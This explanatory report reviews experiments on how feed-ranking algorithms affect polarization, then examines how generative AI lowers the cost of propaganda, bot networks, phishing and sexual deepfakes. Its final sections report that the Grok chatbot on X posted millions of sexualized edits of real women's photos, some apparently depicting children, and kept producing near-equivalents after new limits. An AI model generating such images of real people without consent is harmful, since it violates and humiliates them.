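The largest set of experiments came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. It recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. The academics took no money from Meta, but the company was closely involved in choosing the questions and methods, as Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* points out.

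The simplest experiment gave people on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these people spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. But on both platforms, they also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarization did not change significantly.

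Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, also for three months. Facebook's own data scientists had found that misinformation and toxicity were especially common among reshares, so removing reshares looked promising. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

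Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular theory that Facebook polarizes people by showing them too much from their own side. For a random half of the 23,377 users in the experiment, the software ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. It lowered them as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. Like-minded sources then supplied 36% of what these users saw, compared with 54% for the other half. More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side.

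None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. When people in the changed group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the others to react to it or comment.

Later papers from the project had similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the vote. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential ads targeted the party's own supporters.

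*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to sources known for repeated misinformation by about 70%. Again, attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that there was little to remove. The average Facebook participant lost about three of 250 posts a day. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it sharing misinformation twice, so misleading posts from other sources stayed in the feed.

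For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups, far more than for the average user. The heaviest consumers of these sources in the experiment didn't measurably change their views either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

### The emergency measures

In early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of election fraud. The changes also affected participants who had kept the ranked feed for comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used separate data from Meta to estimate the effect of the changes. From the election until March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than usual.

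The emergency measures covered roughly 51 of the 91 days in the experiment by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Readers could easily conclude from this that Facebook's normal ranking protected people from misinformation. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days, then without them the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less than the chronological one. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently, but it suggests that the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content.

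According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They said their paper had acknowledged this limit and its overall conclusions stood. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Meta said it had been open about them. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

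The measures could have affected the findings on attitudes in either direction. They made the ranked and chronological feeds differ more in untrustworthy content, which should have made any effect of that content easier to detect. But if they also made the ranked feed less hostile, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of Facebook and could have missed harm that the normal version does. The experiment with political ads covered only the weeks before the vote, so measures introduced afterwards can hardly explain why it found no effect.

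### Turning X's ranking on and off

Another limitation of the Meta experiments was that participants had already been using ranked feeds, many of them for years. The researchers could remove the ranking but not any effects it had already had. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, which made it possible to test switching in both directions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this without the company's cooperation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks.

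About a quarter of these people (1,206) had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who switched would be more conservative than one who stayed about 53% of the time. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

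Turning the ranking off had no such effect. If returning to the chronological feed reversed the change, people who left the ranked feed should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations to the left. The estimate was 0.017 to the right, and with 3,759 people, this part of the experiment would very likely have detected a shift of 0.12. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

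Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each user's ranked feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the ranked feed. Political activists also appeared more often in the ranked feed, and news organisations appeared less than half as often as in the chronological one.

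People who were new to the ranked feed discovered some of these activists and followed them, so the activists' posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for people who hadn't. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had probably found such accounts years earlier, and they kept following them after turning the ranking off.

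The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on opinions. No participant switched to the ranked feed and then back, so the researchers had to infer the lasting effect by comparing different people. Among those who started on the chronological feed, only 556 shared the list of accounts they followed. Switching to the ranked feed raised the share following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points. People may also keep an opinion once they have formed it, regardless of whom they follow.

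People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but people who like to control what they see may react differently in ways the survey didn't measure. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. A platform whose ranking favoured liberal posts might move people the other way. Earlier research found that Twitter's ranking favoured the right even before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership doesn't fully explain this bias.

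If the same thing happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiments may have found no effect from removing the ranking because it had already changed people's opinions. According to the Stanford GSB article, the null results don't show that social media never created polarization.

### Less hostility and more hostility

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how much political hostility people saw. A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed on X, and a language model checked the political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The software counted a post as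 hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the experiment, about one post in ten met that standard.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three were a baseline. In one experiment, with 727 people, the software moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from the user's own political side. In both, the remaining participants kept their normal feeds. Everyone then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

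| | Less hostility | More hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, in surveys within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Both changes in warmth after the experiment were only just statistically significant. For the group that saw less hostility, the plausible range for the change was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Reassuringly, though, the two experiments produced opposite effects, and surveys placed among the posts gave similar results to those taken afterwards.

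Surprisingly, adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. The software pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day in one experiment and added only 11 in the other. The added posts may have been more striking than the ones people normally saw, or the true effects may differ more than these estimates suggest.

Three quarters of the participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X. They didn't spend significantly more or less time there, or like and repost at a significantly different rate, although a study of this size could have missed small differences. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1 degrees to about three years of growth in American polarization, but they surveyed people's feelings the day after the experiment ended, so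 it is unclear whether the extra warmth lasted another week.

### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar browser extension for much longer. Their experiment included 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. They tested five rankings, choosing two themselves and selecting the other three through a competition among researchers. The table shows how each ranking changed affective polarization, in standard deviations.

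| Ranking | What the software did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
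| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as people warmed to the other side and cooled towards their own. All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, so the three rankings without statistically significant effects may still have had small ones, and the study can't establish which ranking was best.

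Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. These changes are tiny, but the increase on X is some evidence against the idea that people must spend less time on a platform when its feed is less divisive. The exception was Diverse Approval, whose users spent less time on X.

Most of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test did not change significantly. They found no effect on well-being, empathy across party lines or support for partisan violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both rankings added posts from accounts users didn't follow to their feeds, perhaps in place of posts they valued.

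With ten outcomes, some apparent effects may be due to chance. If none of the rankings had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one outcome passed the usual 5% threshold. The fall in polarization is more credible because it resembles what Piccardi and colleagues had found on X. The study also lost many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the rankings, so it probably didn't create the effect, but those who stayed may have been unusually patient. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change the feeds on participants' phones.

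### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Time with the changed feed | What changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | Fewer like-minded sources | None measurable |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Nearly 16,000 on Facebook or Instagram | Three months | Fewer untrustworthy sources | None measurable |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Seven weeks | Ranking turned on or off | None measurable |
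| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Seven days | Less or more political hostility | Fell with less hostility (2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party) and rose with more hostility (2.5 degrees colder) |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to about five months | Five alternative rankings | Fell by 0.027 standard deviations |

The experiments' results are all compatible with a small effect on polarization, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations, but an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would have been close to the limit of what the Nyhan study could detect. Paying people to leave Facebook in 2020 reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

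The feed changes also differed greatly in how much they reduced hostility. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded sources by a third, people saw only about one fewer uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts a day per user (median 22). The two studies defined hostility differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A post's hostility may matter much more than whether it comes from the reader's own side.

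Facebook users also see less politics than the participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020. Politics and social issues made up 32% of the average participant's feed, partly because the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any. An effect measured on these participants would probably be smaller among typical Facebook users.

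Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which attitudes it measures. The ranked feed on X changed people's opinions about the investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine but not their feelings towards the two parties, so an experiment that measured only polarization would have found no effect. People may revise a view on a current event fairly easily but change their feelings about a party only slowly.

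### What changing one feed can't show

Even the largest of these experiments, by Nyhan and colleagues, changed the feeds of only about 12,000 people on a platform with 231 million American users, or roughly one in 20,000, while everyone else kept posting as before.

Suppose a calmer ranking reduces a person's polarization in two ways. It has a direct effect, d, on the person whose feed changes. It also has an indirect effect through other people's behaviour, which would reach a size of s if every feed changed. If a share p of users get the new ranking, and the indirect effect grows in proportion to p:

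reduction for people with the new ranking = d + (s × p)

reduction for people with the old ranking = s × p

The experiment measures the first line minus the second, which is d. If d is 0.03 and s is 0.20, it measures a 0.03 reduction in polarization, although changing everyone's feed would produce a reduction of 0.23. If s is instead −0.05, the experiment still measures a 0.03 reduction, but changing everyone's feed would increase polarization by 0.02.

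Part of the indirect effect would come from friends. People who see fewer insults have fewer to share, so their friends may see fewer too. Stray and colleagues expect this to make a change more effective when a whole platform adopts it than in an experiment, where a participant's friends can still read and pass on insults from all their other contacts.

How creators respond to ranking may matter even more. The Polish party that turned to negative posts after Facebook's 2018 change was responding to what worked with its whole audience. If one follower in 20,000 gets a calmer feed, the party has no reason to change its posts. So even the experiments with chronological feeds mostly rearranged posts that people had written for the old ranking.

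Creators might not respond to a new ranking as its designers hope. If the ranking favored compassion, a politician could attack immigrants through a moving story about a crime victim. Some of the angriest users might move to another platform. Researchers can't test this with a few thousand volunteers, because creators would have little reason to adapt their posts for so small an audience.

A simulation can change everyone's feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed and found that engagement fell on average but spread more evenly across the accounts people followed. But the simulated users could see only accounts they had retweeted before, so the result came entirely from how they divided their attention. The result offers little guidance on what creators would post under a chronological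 feed.

A better test would change the feeds of whole communities chosen at random and compare them with communities that kept the old ranking. This would capture much of the effect that reaches people through their friends, as the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges did. It would still miss some of the effect on creators, since a national politician would be unlikely to change their posts for a few towns. Randomizing entire countries would give national politicians a reason to adapt, but there are few countries to compare and they differ in many other ways. Facebook's 2018 change gave politicians and publishers a reason to adapt, but no randomly chosen group kept the old ranking, so outsiders can't tell how much of what followed the change caused.

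## What does generative AI make cheaper, and when does that matter?

People wrote, filmed or edited the posts that did harm in Myanmar, India and Christchurch. Generative AI can now do most of that work for very little money. This should lead to a lot more harm if the work of making posts was what limited people before, but it may lead to hardly any more if they were limited by the difficulty of finding an audience or changing anyone's mind.

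### From making to harm

The harm can be split into three steps: making the content, getting it seen, and affecting the people who see it or appear in it. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency made posts and got them seen, but it seems to have failed to affect the people who saw them, and cheaper posts would not have helped with that.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, found strong evidence that generative AI can produce fakes but much less evidence about what happens afterwards. It attributed the shortage to gaps in research and did not conclude that manipulation campaigns fail. Experts also disagreed about whether distribution was the main obstacle to manipulating the public.

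### The price of a propaganda post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much a propagandist could save on short social media posts. Press reports about Russian operations suggested that workers earned roughly $1.40 to $9.50 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a human-written post cost about 44 cents on average. A language model could write one for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

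The real saving was smaller, because somebody usually had to check what the model wrote. If a worker can check five posts in the time it takes to write one, and half of the model's posts are usable, the worker gets 2.5 usable posts in that time, and the labour cost per usable post falls by 60%. Musser put the possible saving at up to 70%. Models have become much more reliable since 2023, so an operator today could probably skip most of the checking and save nearly all of the 44 cents.

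Longer texts took propagandists more effort. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that to produce full-length articles, they had to take shortcuts or hire people, and either could expose the operation. A model that writes the article in seconds therefore also helps them keep the operation secret.

But operators also need fake accounts and ways to reach people, and Musser warned that these may cost more than the content.

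### Was there ever a shortage of lies?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that disinformation costs far more to distribute than to make. One of their examples is an AI-generated picture, posted on Twitter in May 2023, that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon and briefly moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. An old photo of a bombing might have worked as well, and a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes. The hoax spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

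In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that misinformation was never in short supply. Most of what is online is free, yet the average person in a rich democracy sees very little of it. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than supply. People also have limited time to read, so a new falsehood mostly competes with old ones.

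They also doubted that better fakes would make much difference. Reliable news is so much more common than misinformation that they estimate AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to offset the difference. This is a good argument about the news people read overall, but it doesn't rule out serious harm from a single rumour. The WhatsApp messages about child kidnappers did such harm in India in 2018, though they were surely a tiny share of what Indians read that year.

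### Two invented prices

The same tools can matter little for one harm and a great deal for another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a propaganda video costs $500 to make and $4,500 to get seen. A budget of $1 million pays for 200 videos. If AI cuts the cost of making each one to $5, the total per video falls from $5,000 to $4,505, and the same budget pays for about 222 videos, or 11% more. Even if the videos were free to make, the gain would barely change, because getting each one seen would still cost $4,500.

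Suppose a man wants a fake nude of a colleague. He could commission one for $200 or use an app that charges 10 cents. He doesn't need to pay for an audience, so the app cuts his total cost by a factor of 2,000.

Real prices have moved in the same direction. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that sellers on a large forum for sexual deepfakes asked $87.50 on average for a custom video. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude, and found that a picture cost 64 cents on average and 6 cents at the lowest. The average forum price was about 137 times higher, although it was for a video rather than a picture. Forum buyers also had to tell a stranger what they wanted and typically waited 16 hours for a reply, while some of the websites deliver in about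 15 seconds.

A price 2,000 times lower can change who the victims are, though it won't produce 2,000 times as many fake nudes, since most people don't want one at any price. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual fakes in early 2026 from a board on 4chan, an anonymous message site. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Older tools required skill and many pictures of the target, but newer ones can work from a single photo. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the MrDeepFakes forum officially allowed only celebrities and 4chan has no such rule. Still, there was clearly demand for fakes of non-celebrities, since requests for them outnumbered requests for celebrities almost three to one.

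### Harm without an audience or belief

Harms also differ in what has to happen after somebody makes the content.

| | Needs a large audience? | Needs people to believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | Usually | Usually |
| Scam call in a cloned voice | No | Yes |
| Fabricated sexual image | No | No |

Some propaganda is an exception because it aims only to distract people or bury other posts, so it hardly matters whether anyone believes it. But the table explains why Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about voice scams and sexual deepfakes than about disinformation. A scammer who imitates a woman's son on the phone, for example, has to fool only her.

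A sexual deepfake may harm the woman it depicts even when nobody believes it is real. According to *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), these images often carry a watermark, the label "AI-generated" or a caption stating that they don't show the person, and people still share them. The woman has still lost control over how others see her body. Colleagues who know the image is fake can still mock her with it, and she may never find out which of them have looked. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that the people requesting such images wanted sexual gratification but, more fundamentally, control and power, and that many wanted to humiliate the victim publicly. Proving the image false doesn't prevent that humiliation, so tools that detect fakes can help a platform find and remove the image but can't undo the injury.

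### Can cheap content buy an audience?

The propaganda video example assumed that reaching an audience always costs $4,500. That is reasonable if the propagandist pays for advertising, but less so on a feed like TikTok's, where software recommends videos to strangers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves noted, when discussing entertainment, that a video's content matters on such platforms, not who made it.

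Suppose one video in 100 reaches, without paid promotion, as many people as $4,500 of promotion would. At $500 a video, each widely seen video costs $50,000 on average, so paying for an audience is much cheaper. At $5 a video, the average falls to $500, and the $1 million budget produces 2,000 widely seen videos instead of the 222 it would with paid promotion. In practice, the odds would get worse as more people tried this, because viewers have limited time. Even so, cheaper production can lower the cost of distribution, so the two are less separate than the sceptics' argument requires.

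There is some evidence that AI-generated content can find an audience without a famous account behind it. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) examined misleading posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes, the site's system for adding context. The AI-generated posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were significantly more likely to go viral than the others. They were also more entertaining, but people found them less believable and less harmful, so the posts that spread this way may not be the ones that deceive people. The sample leaves out posts too obscure for anyone to correct.

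Fake accounts are cheap too. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), passing the text-message check for a new account cost an average of 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. About ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments. These prices are consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because fake views don't reach real people, whose attention remains expensive.

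Generative AI can also help fake accounts avoid detection. Investigators often find coordinated accounts by their identical posts, as Musser notes, but a model can word every post differently. In a 2025 experiment described in Small Wars Journal, researchers bought fake engagement on seven platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts produced over 100,000 interactions with little detection. The article also reported that AI-run accounts now blended into real conversations.

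### Tailoring, conversation and language

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier doubted that AI would make personalized misinformation much more effective. They wrote that models had no direct information about individual users and could not lower the cost of reaching them. In a footnote, they called the idea of chatbots befriending people on social media and then feeding them misinformation "entirely speculative".

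A reader disagreed in a comment on Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of their essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* The reader argued that software that could write messages for one person and keep the conversation going would be a major change, not just a saving. The reader was right that AI can do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a phishing email that a model wrote in 2024 from an AI-written profile of the target. Companion apps, whose users chat with an artificial friend, have attracted tens of millions of people. A network of fake accounts, apparently the one Schneier and Sanders cited, also held automated conversations, according to the University of Cambridge.

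Labour was probably also scarcest in conversation. A propagandist can show one post to a million people, but someone has to write every reply in a private chat, and a person can keep up only so many chats at once. Software that writes the replies removes that limit. It is less certain that this makes propaganda more effective. Some persuasion experiments found that tailoring a message to its reader added about 3 percentage points to its effect, while others found little or no gain.

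Foreign propagandists and swindlers also used to need staff who could write convincingly in their victims' language. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that AI might help outsiders sound more like locals. Such help could matter most in languages that platforms moderate badly, as Facebook did with Burmese. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that their evidence came mainly from rich democracies with strong news media, and that they couldn't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

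The argument about distribution also doesn't cover the loss of trust in genuine evidence, including the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real recordings as fake. A politician can do this even if no particular fake reaches an audience, as long as voters know that fakes exist. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) describes a related worry, that checking a claim now takes so much more effort than generating one that trusting anything stops making economic sense. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued that nobody needs AI to cast doubt on genuine evidence. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before convincing voice clones were widely available.

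### How the 2023 arguments have aged

The sceptics' descriptions of the technology are out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that most generated videos were short and less convincing than generated images. By early 2026, videos made up 34% of the sexual fakes that Cui and colleagues collected, although most lasted only five to eight seconds. Kapoor and Narayanan also expected AI to make little difference to phishing, because email filters and browsers already blocked most attacks. But according to the 2026 safety report, AI has very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing.

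Their conclusion about political disinformation has held up better. The same report still finds that distribution often costs more than generation, and that the use of AI to influence people is documented but not yet widespread. AI companies that investigated covert campaigns run with their models found little sign that people had shared the output widely. Only about 1% of social media posts flagged as misleading were classified as AI-generated, though this misses any fakes that nobody recognised. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed generative AI in the 2024 elections.

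### A generator inside the platform

In 2023 it still made sense to treat making and distributing pictures as separate steps, because people generated a picture with one company's tool and posted it on another's site. A generator built into a platform combines the two steps. If someone asks for an altered picture in a public reply, the result can appear beneath the original photo, where followers of the person pictured can see it. The person asking needs no skill, second website or followers. X's built-in chatbot, Grok, produced an estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, according to a report that Cui and colleagues cite.

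Responsibility is simpler when the company that spreads a picture also made it. That company can refuse to make the picture, which a platform can't do when the fake was made elsewhere.

### The forecast of daily attacks

Johnson, Sear and Illari (2023) predicted in *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* that bad actors would use AI to carry out attacks almost daily by early 2024. They defined bad actors as online communities in which at least two of the 20 latest posts contained hate speech or extreme nationalism.

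They had no data on AI attacks, so they borrowed a pattern from trading algorithms that attacked electronic markets and hackers who attacked infrastructure. In both cases, the time between successful attacks had shrunk as the attackers gained experience:

nth gap = first gap ÷ n^β

The exponent β determines how quickly the gaps shrink. Johnson and colleagues set the first gap at about 100 days, roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of models. If β is 2, the next gaps are 25, 11 and 6 days, and they reach a single day about five months after the first attack, compared with about 17 months if β is 1. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on β, whose value was taken from other kinds of attack.

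Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack, which the paper doesn't define precisely. If any abusive use of AI counts, the forecast had come true years earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a Telegram group in which people had publicly shared more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes by July 2020, or about 110 a day even if spread over the previous two and a half years. If only successful campaigns by extremist communities count, nobody seems to have counted them, but daily success in early 2024 looks doubtful because the 2026 safety report found that AI influence was not yet widespread.

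Johnson and colleagues also expected basic models such as GPT-2, released in 2019, to dominate, because anyone could run them on a laptop without filters. They were partly right, in that most of the sexual fakes on 4chan came from freely available models without filters, though these were much newer systems that make images and video. But the network that Schneier and Sanders cited appeared to use ChatGPT, despite its filters. A daily count would in any case be a poor measure of harm, because it counts a propaganda post that nobody reads the same as a fake nude sent to a girl's classmates.

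## What has generative AI done to sexual abuse imagery?

Deepfakes began as pornography. In late 2017 a Reddit user who went by "deepfakes" started posting videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces onto porn performers' bodies. Reddit banned the community around these videos in February 2018, but similar forums, including MrDeepFakes, carried on elsewhere. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The programmer withdrew it within days because of bad publicity, but imitators soon replaced it.

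### Nudify apps and schools

These imitators are now known as "nudify" apps. Their makers have advertised on mainstream platforms, so people can come across the apps without searching. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of repeatedly getting such ads past its reviewers. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), describes a similar problem. Members of the public told the IWF, a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and works to remove them, that ads on mainstream social media had led them to sites offering explicit chats with simulated child characters, along with criminal images.

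Children use nudify apps on each other. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims. Investigators linked 11 boys to making the pictures or sharing them on WhatsApp and Telegram. In Romania, one high-school student made fake nudes of 11 classmates. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities, and from the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers, though teenagers may be easier to catch.

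In research by the UK Safer Internet Centre, which IWF cites, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. The share who make them could be much smaller, since one boy in a school of 1,000 pupils would produce the same figure by showing a single picture to 120 others. But the figure still suggests that a typical secondary school has had at least one case or soon will.

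### Sixteen days on X

Until the end of 2025, most people who wanted a fake nude had to use a specialised app, bot or forum. On 29 December, according to The Independent, X added a feature for altering real photos with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People began asking Grok's account on X to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted the results publicly.

The trend took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Some of the women in the sexualized images were actresses or influencers, and others seemed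 to be ordinary users of the site. One of them wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualized picture of herself.

On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X limited the feature to paying users. The number of images dropped sharply, but anyone willing to pay could continue. On 14 January, with several governments investigating, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

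### How many of the pictures were abusive?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and The New York Times each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual, using separate data. CCDH is a British campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and X appealed.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
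| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

CCDH and the Times both used AI to sort the pictures, and the Times also had people check a selection. CCDH's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. In a random sample of this size, chance would shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point either way. The estimate of 3 million therefore depends almost entirely on how accurately the software sorted the images and what CCDH meant by "sexualized".

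Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the estimate used a broad definition, which included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Musk's joke picture of himself would have counted. At the other extreme, the sample included pictures of women covered only by transparent tape and one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head.

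CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate is based on 101 pictures in the sample, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age adds more uncertainty, because a 16-year-old can be hard to tell from a 19-year-old in a generated picture. Some cases were clear, such as one in which a user had Grok turn a selfie a child took before school into a picture of her in a bikini.

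Neither estimate measures how many people had their pictures altered without consent. CCDH didn't look at what users had asked for, so it couldn't separate edited photos of real women from pictures of women who don't exist. Some people may also have asked for pictures of themselves, and one woman could appear in hundreds of images. Three million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of sexualized images, but it would be wrong to use it as the number of victims.

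Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images in the Times count showed a real woman who hadn't agreed, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, MrDeepFakes, which closed in 2025, held 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak. Those videos were generally far more explicit than a bikini picture, so this comparison covers volume but not severity.

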